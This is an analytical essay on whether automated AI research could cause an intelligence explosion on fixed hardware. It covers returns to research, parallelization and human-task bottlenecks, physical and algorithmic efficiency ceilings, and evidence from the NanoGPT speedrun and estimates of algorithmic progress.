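A β below zero means that each percentage improvement makes the next one easier to find. Even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

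We cannot tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of experiments at the scale of the largest AI models constant. Since the regression also controls for training compute, the estimate for the model that counts these experiments depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. However, if the model with raw compute were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed its estimate so much.

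The table also depends on the assumption that better software provides more AI researchers but no more experiments. The objection's supporters can reply that efficiency also reduces the compute needed for experiments. If each doubling of software quality halves the compute needed to run an experiment as well as an AI researcher, both inputs double. Research effort then doubles whatever the elasticity is, and the condition returns to λ > β. This is a good answer to the compute argument, provided that the efficiency gains apply to experiments as much as to running models.

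The objection fails if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. A developer that uses more efficient training to build a larger model also needs larger experiments to improve it, so the number it can run stays the same. It could instead stop enlarging its models for a time and use the saved compute for more experiments, or learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate from runs a thousandth as large multiplies the number of experiments by 1,000 only once, which leaves the condition for explosive growth unchanged. To change that condition, developers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

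Ho and Whitfill consider the case with an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, and use this share as its weight. If only the number of AI researchers grows, r falls by two thirds, so their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. If each doubling of software quality also let the same compute run 1.41 times as many experiments, which is half as much progress on a logarithmic scale, the estimates would be 0.8 to 1.3 instead. Whether r is above 1 can therefore depend on a modest difference in how much efficiency helps experiments.

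### How far researchers can divide the work

Extra AI researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time. The standard equation allows for some duplicated work through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. If λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 11 billion times as many researchers could make a year's progress in five minutes.

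In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) rejects this implication, using the example of a robot factory that brings in a vast number of engineers. The engineers cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. Better tools could shorten the work. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. But at any moment, the existing tools limit how much research effort the factory can use.

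Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology". Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for using them together. This leads to three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology that the research is improving, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
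- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

The research equation can illustrate the difference. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the speed of progress is proportional to A^1.2. Add a cap on this speed that starts at its present level and rises as software improves. If growth begins at 100% a year, the outcomes are:

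| Cap on the speed of progress | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rises as A^1.2 or faster | Blow-up after 5 years |
| Rises as A^1.1 | Blow-up after 10 years |
| Rises in proportion to A | Exponential growth, doubling about every 8 months |

The value of r is 1.33 in every row, so historical estimates of r cannot show by themselves that automated research would keep accelerating. They are still informative, because in Trammell's model an r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs.

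More chips cannot shorten some parts of AI research. Each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous step, so extra compute lets a laboratory run more experiments in parallel but does not necessarily finish any one of them sooner. A faster kernel shortens each step, but only up to its maximum speedup. A laboratory also cannot avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions.

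Coordination is another limit. A million AI researchers need a million useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results. Copies of the same model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. But a new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew and needs no training period, so automation could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Future systems might also be more varied than human teams and get better at choosing research directions, which would help even without more copies.

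Almost nobody has measured how these limits change as technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can raise that size. If they hardly raised it, the extra AI researchers made possible by further efficiency gains would soon have nothing new to do.

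## The view that efficiency and capability must both improve

The research equation adds AI researchers together as if they were interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that a large enough group of AI systems could make up for a skill that none of them has.

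Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Capability improvements help research by increasing the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency improvements help by increasing the output from each unit of compute on those tasks.

### The Baumol effect

The model adapts *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which builds on a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in one sector, such as farming, that sector tends to shrink as a share of the economy, and slowly improving services make up more of it. Growth then depends increasingly on work that is essential but hard to improve. For example, Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than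 people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. Human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents instead of reading it all.

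### How the model works

The model has six main quantities:

- L is the number of human researchers, which stays fixed.
- Z is the stock of compute that runs AI researchers, which also stays fixed.
- α (alpha) is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- ν (nu) is efficiency, the output of one unit of compute on a task that AI can do.
- X = νZ is effective compute. It measures the AI workforce in units of human researchers.
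- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It lies between 0 and 1, so extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

Tadepalli uses "efficiency" and "capability" slightly differently from their usual meanings. If a model starts to write better code at the same cost, most people would call that a capability gain, but Tadepalli counts it as efficiency because AI could already do the task. Only a newly possible task counts as capability. Efficiency here also refers to running AI researchers, so a speedup that applies only to training, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% saving for Gemini, does not directly raise ν.

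The developer divides people and compute among the tasks to get as much research as possible. If compute is plentiful, AI does every task it can and people do the rest. Research capacity is then

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L).

If compute is too scarce for the number of tasks AI can do, people also work on those tasks, and capacity is L + X. The table shows research capacity as a multiple of the human workforce, with L = 1 and σ = 0.5.

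| Effective compute, X | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

### Why efficiency alone is not enough

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and becomes more and more efficient at them. Capacity rises from 11 to 55 to 93 times the human workforce, but it never exceeds 100 times, even with unlimited effective compute. The tasks that only people can do set this limit:

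L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Part of the limit comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks. When AI takes over 90% of the work, the same people can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. If σ is 0, this is the only benefit, and the limit is L/(1−α), or 10 times the human workforce. This is Amdahl's law, with α as the fraction of the work that speeds up. If σ is 0.5, plentiful output on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human output, and the limit rises to 100 times the workforce. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it is about 370 times.

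Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. This is the closest published figure to α. If α were 0.26 and σ were 0.5, unlimited efficiency could raise research capacity only 1.8-fold. The true α is probably higher, since AI also does work under closer supervision, but the example shows how low the limit is when people still do most of the tasks.

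A fixed α below 1 therefore allows only a one-time increase in research capacity. Aghion and colleagues found the same for ideas in the economy as a whole. If ideas get harder to find and AI takes over more research tasks only once, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. This also weakens an argument in Anthropic's work. *When AI builds itself* suggests that the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude models never acquire good research taste and people keep setting directions, which is a few percent of the work. If the human share stayed at 5%, research capacity could reach at most 20 times the human workforce with σ at 0, or 400 times with σ at 0.5. As capacity neared that limit, progress would slow because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Acceleration would continue only if the human share kept shrinking.

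In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks done by people never reaches zero, but it can shrink quickly enough for progress to accelerate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 model of the whole economy by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. It contrasts this with several other models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth.

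### Why capability alone is not enough

Now suppose that X stays at 10 while AI learns to do more tasks. Going from 50% to 90% of tasks raises capacity from 3.6 to 11. Going from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. People whose tasks AI has taken over are more useful helping it with those tasks than moving to the last 1%. However capable AI becomes, research capacity cannot exceed L + X, the total number of human and AI researchers.

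New capabilities make this workforce more productive but do not enlarge it. If the number of chips is fixed, only efficiency gains can enlarge it. Without those gains, the workforce stays the same size while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Economic history offers some support for the idea that automation is most beneficial when machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied productivity growth in key sectors of the US economy. They found that automation's main benefit came from moving tasks to machines whose productivity was rising quickly. Machine productivity grew at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general improvements combined. Moving tasks to machines that never improved would have brought much less benefit.

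### The two conditions

To find out when progress accelerates, Tadepalli links capability and efficiency to the level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = cA^η.

A 1% rise in A therefore shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by about μ% (mu) and raises efficiency by about η% (eta). The constant c only sets the units. As A rises, the limit set by human tasks grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the AI workforce grows as A^η. Research capacity eventually grows at the slower of these two rates.

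The growth rate of technology is still δR^λ A^(−β), as in the standard equation. For it to keep rising, both of these ratios must exceed 1:

- efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β
- capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Suppose λ = 0.8, β = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and η = 1, so efficiency returns are 1.33. If μ is 0.3, capability returns are only 0.8, and in the long run each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 8%. Making η ten times as large would not change this. Raising μ to 0.5 would bring capability returns to 1.33 as well, and each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by 15%.

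Efficiency returns are the usual returns to research, r, applied to how efficiently AI researchers run. The condition on capability is new. If AI could do every task, research capacity would be L + X and only the efficiency condition would remain, although Tadepalli cautions that fully automated research needs a different model.

As with the standard equation, failing a condition slows growth but puts no ceiling on technology.

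### Estimating the returns

A has no natural units, but this doesn't matter for ratios of growth rates. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Capability returns are the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest. According to Tadepalli, the company rated how far AI had automated each of 378 categories of work but published only totals.

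Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Horizons on METR's tasks have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert horizons into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that work follows a Pareto distribution by task length, so the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles. At the baseline estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If half of all research still required people, one doubling would reduce that share to 20% and the next to 8%.

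| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5 times a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 (2.4 times a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 (6.9 times a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Pareto index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 means multiplying by e^0.92 each year. Efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling that acceleration requires. Capability returns are

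(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86),

which comes to 3.45 before rounding the inputs, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At the baseline, the capability condition would hold even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. With σ at 0, capability returns would still be about 1.35.

Tadepalli then drew random values for the six inputs 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
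| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the true value of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Both conditions held in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

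### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, and Tadepalli says the data cannot support a precise probability even if the model is right.

The efficiency estimate shows how much depends on such choices. It is a weighted average of four rates. Half the weight goes to the only rate that concerns running models, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That rate is 1.17 a year, but it comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half. The other three rates concern training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for language models counting only gains that do not depend on scale. Leaving out the lowest rate would raise efficiency returns from 1.07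 to about 1.26. If the spread stayed the same, the efficiency condition would then hold in about 70% of draws instead of 56%.

The estimate of efficiency returns depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, but other researchers also contribute to efficiency gains. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would put efficiency returns at about 4.4. Counting compute for experiments as research effort raises the growth rate of effort to 1.15 and lowers efficiency returns to 0.8.

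The capability estimate looks safer but depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind the baseline value of k took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. Even with the lower k, capability returns would be about 1.4 if the other inputs stayed at their baselines. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli takes it from models of the wider economy.

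The model also leaves out two major uses of compute, training new models and running experiments. AI researchers compete with experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck and an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a laboratory should run no AI researchers. That is too strong if AI also does the coding and analysis that experiments need, but the laboratory would still have to divide its chips between the two. A shortage of experiments could keep progress from accelerating even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

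Another omission could make the model too pessimistic. The model would count an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, even if the AI's choices also reduced the number of experiments needed.

### What this means for bounded speedups

The convergence argument is that speedups run out. In Tadepalli's model, speedups could not sustain acceleration by themselves even if they never ran out, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually hold research back.

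Efficiency is also essential in the model. New learning methods that let AI do more tasks, but never made it cheaper or better at the tasks it could already do, would also fail to sustain self-improvement. On Tadepalli's estimates, efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short. A policy that reduced efficiency returns by about 6% from their baseline could prevent an explosion in the model, whereas slowing capability would have no long-run effect until capability returns fell below efficiency returns.

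Constant-factor speedups alone probably provide too little efficiency growth. The 0.09 estimate is the only one of the four that excludes scale-dependent gains, and it alone would imply efficiency returns of about 0.1, a tenth of what acceleration requires. The estimate is only a rough guide because it covers training models rather than running them.

Efficiency also cannot keep meeting its condition if it has a ceiling. Tadepalli assumes that ν rises with A without limit. If ν had a maximum, so would the AI workforce on fixed chips, and research capacity could never exceed the number of human researchers plus that maximum workforce. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so growth would eventually slow, however capable AI became.

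The acceleration before that point could be large or small. If efficiency sets the pace and rises by a factor of E before reaching its ceiling, the growth rate of technology rises by a factor of

E^(λ(1 − 1/r_E)).

If λ = 1 and the ceiling is 1,000 times today's efficiency, baseline efficiency returns of 1.07 would make growth only about 1.6 times as fast before efficiency stopped improving. Returns of 2.52, the top of the 95% interval, would make it about 65 times as fast.

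New capabilities would not necessarily remove the limit. AI may be very inefficient at a task it has just learned, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But research still needs the older tasks, and if those already used the minimum possible compute, they would become the bottleneck. A new learning method could raise the limit by making some older work unnecessary or by doing it with fewer operations.

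## How far off the ceilings are

A loop that only improves software stops at the lowest ceiling it cannot raise, and the possible ceilings differ enormously in height. Ord's paper for Forethought lists several. The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same compute, and training data may lack the information that some skills require. A loop could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Nobody can quantify that last possibility, but some of the other ceilings can be roughly estimated.

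### Use of existing chips

Training runs fall short of the peak rate at which their chips can do arithmetic, mainly because processors have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Google reported 46% of peak for its PaLM language model in 2022, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At peak, those runs would have been 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. Newer systems may use their chips better, which would leave less room for speedup.

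A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If speed doubled each time the number of bits was halved, going from 16 bits to 1 would make a chip 16 times as fast. Perfect use of the chip would bring the total speedup to about 40 times. This overstates the possible gain, because some steps in training need more precise numbers.

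### Energy per operation

Better chips could do more computing with the same electricity. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and does up to about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes about 7×10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 250 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit.

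However, each operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes very roughly a thousand logic gates, and an ordinary gate discards about one bit per use. A thousand erasures per operation reduce the remaining room to a factor of about 250,000. Reversible circuits, which keep enough information to run backwards, could in principle go below this limit, but they are far from replacing ordinary processors.

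Silicon will probably reach its limits much sooner, because chips also use energy to charge their wires and lose some through transistors that are switched off. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. Chip designers have since achieved part of that improvement. A software intelligence explosion could not achieve the rest, because a better program does not change how much energy a transistor needs.

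### Proven limits on algorithms

For a few tasks, mathematicians can prove that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of operations. In November 2026, OpenAI proved such a limit for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Comparing every frequency with every sample takes about n² operations for n samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n.

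Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof concerns linear circuits, the standard theoretical model for this kind of task. A circuit starts with the samples, and each gate multiplies two available values by constants and adds the results. Efficiency is measured by the number of gates. OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) gates are enough and that no circuit can perform the task with substantially fewer. Earlier proofs needed restrictions on the circuit. For example, Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof assumed that no constant was larger than 1.

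The best possible circuit saves a factor of √(log n) compared with n log n. The table uses base-2 logarithms and ignores constant factors.

| Samples, n | log n | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 10 | 3.2 times |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 | 4.5 times |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 40 | 6.3 times |
| 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) | 80 | 8.9 times |

This is a scale-dependent gain with no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that in practice it resembles a constant-factor speedup. Increasing the number of samples from a million to about 10²⁴ would only double the saving.

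Actual programs might not run any faster. OpenAI gives no explicit constants for the new circuits, and the model does not count the time spent moving data, which takes most of the running time of real Fourier transforms. Using the chip better can speed up a program more than reducing the number of operations. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the computation to suit graphics chips and made convolutions, an operation that some language models use, up to 7.93 times as fast as in the standard PyTorch library. That is a larger speedup than the ideal circuit would give on a million samples.

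Matrix multiplication matters more for AI, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a transformer. The standard method multiplies two n×n matrices with n³ multiplications. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI proved in the same month that any exact method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications, even if additions aren't counted. For matrices of size 4,096, the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the lower limit is about 67 million, so no exact method can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 1,024.

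Very little of that room may be usable. At the same size, Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs about a fifth as many multiplications, but it requires extra additions and data movement, so AI developers seldom use it. OpenAI also found methods in which the number of operations grows roughly as n^(9/4), but they may be faster only for matrices far larger than anyone needs. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". *What AI math is like* (2026), an essay on a new way to multiply whole numbers, applies the term to most of the algorithms that AI systems have recently discovered.

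These proofs set a lower limit on the computation needed for one matrix multiplication, but a new learning method may need fewer matrix multiplications. Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the computation needed to train a model with given abilities, so estimates of the ceiling on training efficiency rely on comparisons.

### Room for better AI software

Davidson and Houlden made the most detailed of these estimates in their Forethought report on how large a software intelligence explosion could be. They estimate that, from the moment AI can fully automate AI research, training on the same chips could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient, or between a million and ten quadrillion times.

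Davidson and Houlden first compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that training the AI takes about 10²⁸. If the AI and the human are equally capable, the human learns 10,000 times as efficiently. Both figures are uncertain, so they use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for this gap.

They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible:

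| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits behind the best human minds | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
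| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The gain from more data has the widest range. The Chinchilla scaling rule of thumb for language models is to train on about 20 data points per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, but at one data point per second it would process only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. The rule would call for about two million times as many. If the rule applies to brains, which nobody knows, a smaller brain with more data could learn the same things with far less computation.

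Multiplying all the gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of this range to 10, because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

They describe much of this as guesswork, and call the distance to the limits an especially large source of uncertainty in their model. They also note that such gains would far exceed any in the historical record. The largest improvement they cite is a 100-fold rise in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years, whereas even the bottom of their range is a million-fold gain.

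The estimate describes how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, expressed as the extra compute that older software would need to match it. It does not mean that a future developer could train today's models with a millionth of the compute. A simple task may have much less room for savings, since it needs some minimum amount of computation.

Very little of this room comes from running the same learning method faster. At the top of the range, before Davidson and Houlden reduce it, three gains from data account for more than 8 of the 14 orders of magnitude. Most of the other gains involve different learning algorithms. Faster kernels and better use of chips offer perhaps a factor of 2 to 40.

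A distant ceiling can still slow progress early. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research, r, fall by the same amount with each doubling of software quality and reach zero at the limit. Acceleration stops when r falls to 1. With their median starting value of 1.2, this happens after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration stops after an improvement of about 70 times, with more than 9 orders of magnitude left. Progress then continues, but more and more slowly. With a starting value of 2.4, acceleration would last for 58% of the distance.

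Davidson and Houlden assume that r declines steadily, but they say this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or fall much sooner if, for instance, the remaining improvements required enormous experiments. They cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

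### Training a GPT-2-level model

OpenAI's GPT-2 provides a real example of a stack. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which ranks attempts to match the model quickly, OpenAI trained the 1.6-billion-parameter version in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year on average. They add that a fuller measure would also include what models can do and how the gains change with scale.

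The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a more detailed record. Under the rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, entrants train a network on eight H100 chips until its prediction error on a set of web text falls to 3.28. That target matches the error of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, so the times are not comparable with those for the full model. Because the hardware stays the same, the contest is a good test of what software alone can do.

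The NanoGPT speedrun baseline was 45 minutes in May 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how contributors reduced this to 3 minutes by January 2025, made almost no progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds in about three months. In June 2026, *@ypwang61* (Wang, 2026) reported that AI-driven work had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The latest record covered here is from 28 October 2026, when *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a cut from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds.

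| Date | Record | Speedup since previous row | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | | |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 times | about 40% |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | almost none | about 0% |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.3 times | 9% |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 1.8 times | 8% |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's entry | 39.9 seconds | 1.9 times | 16% |
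| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 6.0 times | |

Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the record time falls steeply during 2024, stays flat for half a year, falls gently until mid-2026, then steepens again before dropping almost vertically. The total speedup is about 400-fold over 29 months.

For a long stretch, the individual gains shrank. Brunborg lists the improvements between the records of 214 and 132 seconds. The first four cut the time by an average of about 5% each, and the next 25 by just over 1% each. Many were changes of implementation, such as letting the chips exchange data while they computed. The final step alone brought a larger speedup than all the others since the start of 2025 combined, although someone extrapolating from those 25 steps would have expected little further progress.

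That step changed how the model learns. An n-gram is a short sequence of consecutive words or word fragments. Brunborg's system looks up these sequences and gives the network hints based on them, so the network has less to learn. The speedrun therefore fits the argument that a new learning method can bring large gains after improvements to the old one have become small. But large models may benefit much less, since they learn short word patterns easily and spend most of their training on harder ones.

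By a rough calculation, a factor of at least 65 in the 400-fold speedup must have come from doing less arithmetic. The baseline run trained on about 10 billion word fragments, which takes around 7×10¹⁸ operations. In the 45 minutes it took, its eight H100s could have done about three times as many at their peak 16-bit rate. Perfect use of the chips could therefore have made the run about 3 times as fast, or 6 times if all the arithmetic had used 8-bit numbers.

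AI agents made much smaller gains when the rules allowed fewer kinds of change. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial on a separate track of the contest, where the goal is to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible. Two AI agents could change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the network's parameters), training schedules, initial values and some other settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best agent had cut the number of steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. This was a record, but it suggests that little room remained within those rules, at least for the agents of May 2026. Estimating the room for improvement in the whole task from this one part would therefore be misleading.

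The 6.7-second record doesn't show how much faster the run could get. Another sixfold speedup would cut the time to about 1.1 seconds, and starting the run and checking the result might take up much of that. The contest would then provide little evidence about whether larger models could still gain from better methods.

### What a bounded speedup is worth

Research may speed up less than the computation does. In a simple model from the Forethought report, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of compute for experiments and to the number of AI researchers raised to the power 0.3. If AI does all the research and an efficiency gain increases the number of researchers and experiments by the same factor, progress speeds up by that factor raised to the power 0.8. Using the chips 2.5 times as efficiently would then make progress about twice as fast.

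By the same formula, a tenfold acceleration requires an efficiency gain of about 18 times, which sixteen compounded speedups of 1.2 times each would provide. The speedrun's stack was more than 20 times as large as that, but its gains apply to one small training task, and most would not carry over to all of AI research. If AI also thought faster, a smaller efficiency gain would be enough.

A tenfold acceleration would also mean reaching any ceiling sooner. Davidson and Houlden convert their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude into 6 to 16 years of progress, because the combined effect of more compute and better software has recently grown about tenfold a year. At ten times that pace, software would reach its limits in 7 to 19 months.

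This can happen even if the speedup doesn't grow. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and never speeds it up further. Progress follows the same curve as it would without AI, but each year brings what people alone would have achieved in ten. Ord warns that even this could be dangerously fast.

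## Which kind of gain drove past progress

In the NanoGPT speedrun, one change in how the model learns brought a larger speedup than dozens of earlier tweaks combined. Language models in general also need much less compute than they once did to reach the same performance, and researchers disagree about whether this came from many small improvements, a few new methods or better data. The answer affects how much we can infer from past progress about an AI self-improvement loop that runs on a fixed set of chips.

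### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of this progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and its publication date. They counted it as algorithmic progress when later models did better with the same size and data. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, that trend amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain.

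Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. Their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold, and the equation could not separate better algorithms from better training text. They also warned that some innovations might help only at large scale. Over the same nine years, training compute grew about a million-fold, more than the gain from algorithms.

The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that a laboratory with better algorithms might choose to train on more data, or on less if it is already ahead, and that either choice would bias the estimate. The exponent that links data to performance is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in the fitted equation. Taken at face value, this difference makes the estimated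 growth rate about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to model size, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the bias could also run the other way.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. In a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an alternative and measured the change in compute needed to reach a fixed error.

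| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A newer rule for updating parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way to encode word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 times |
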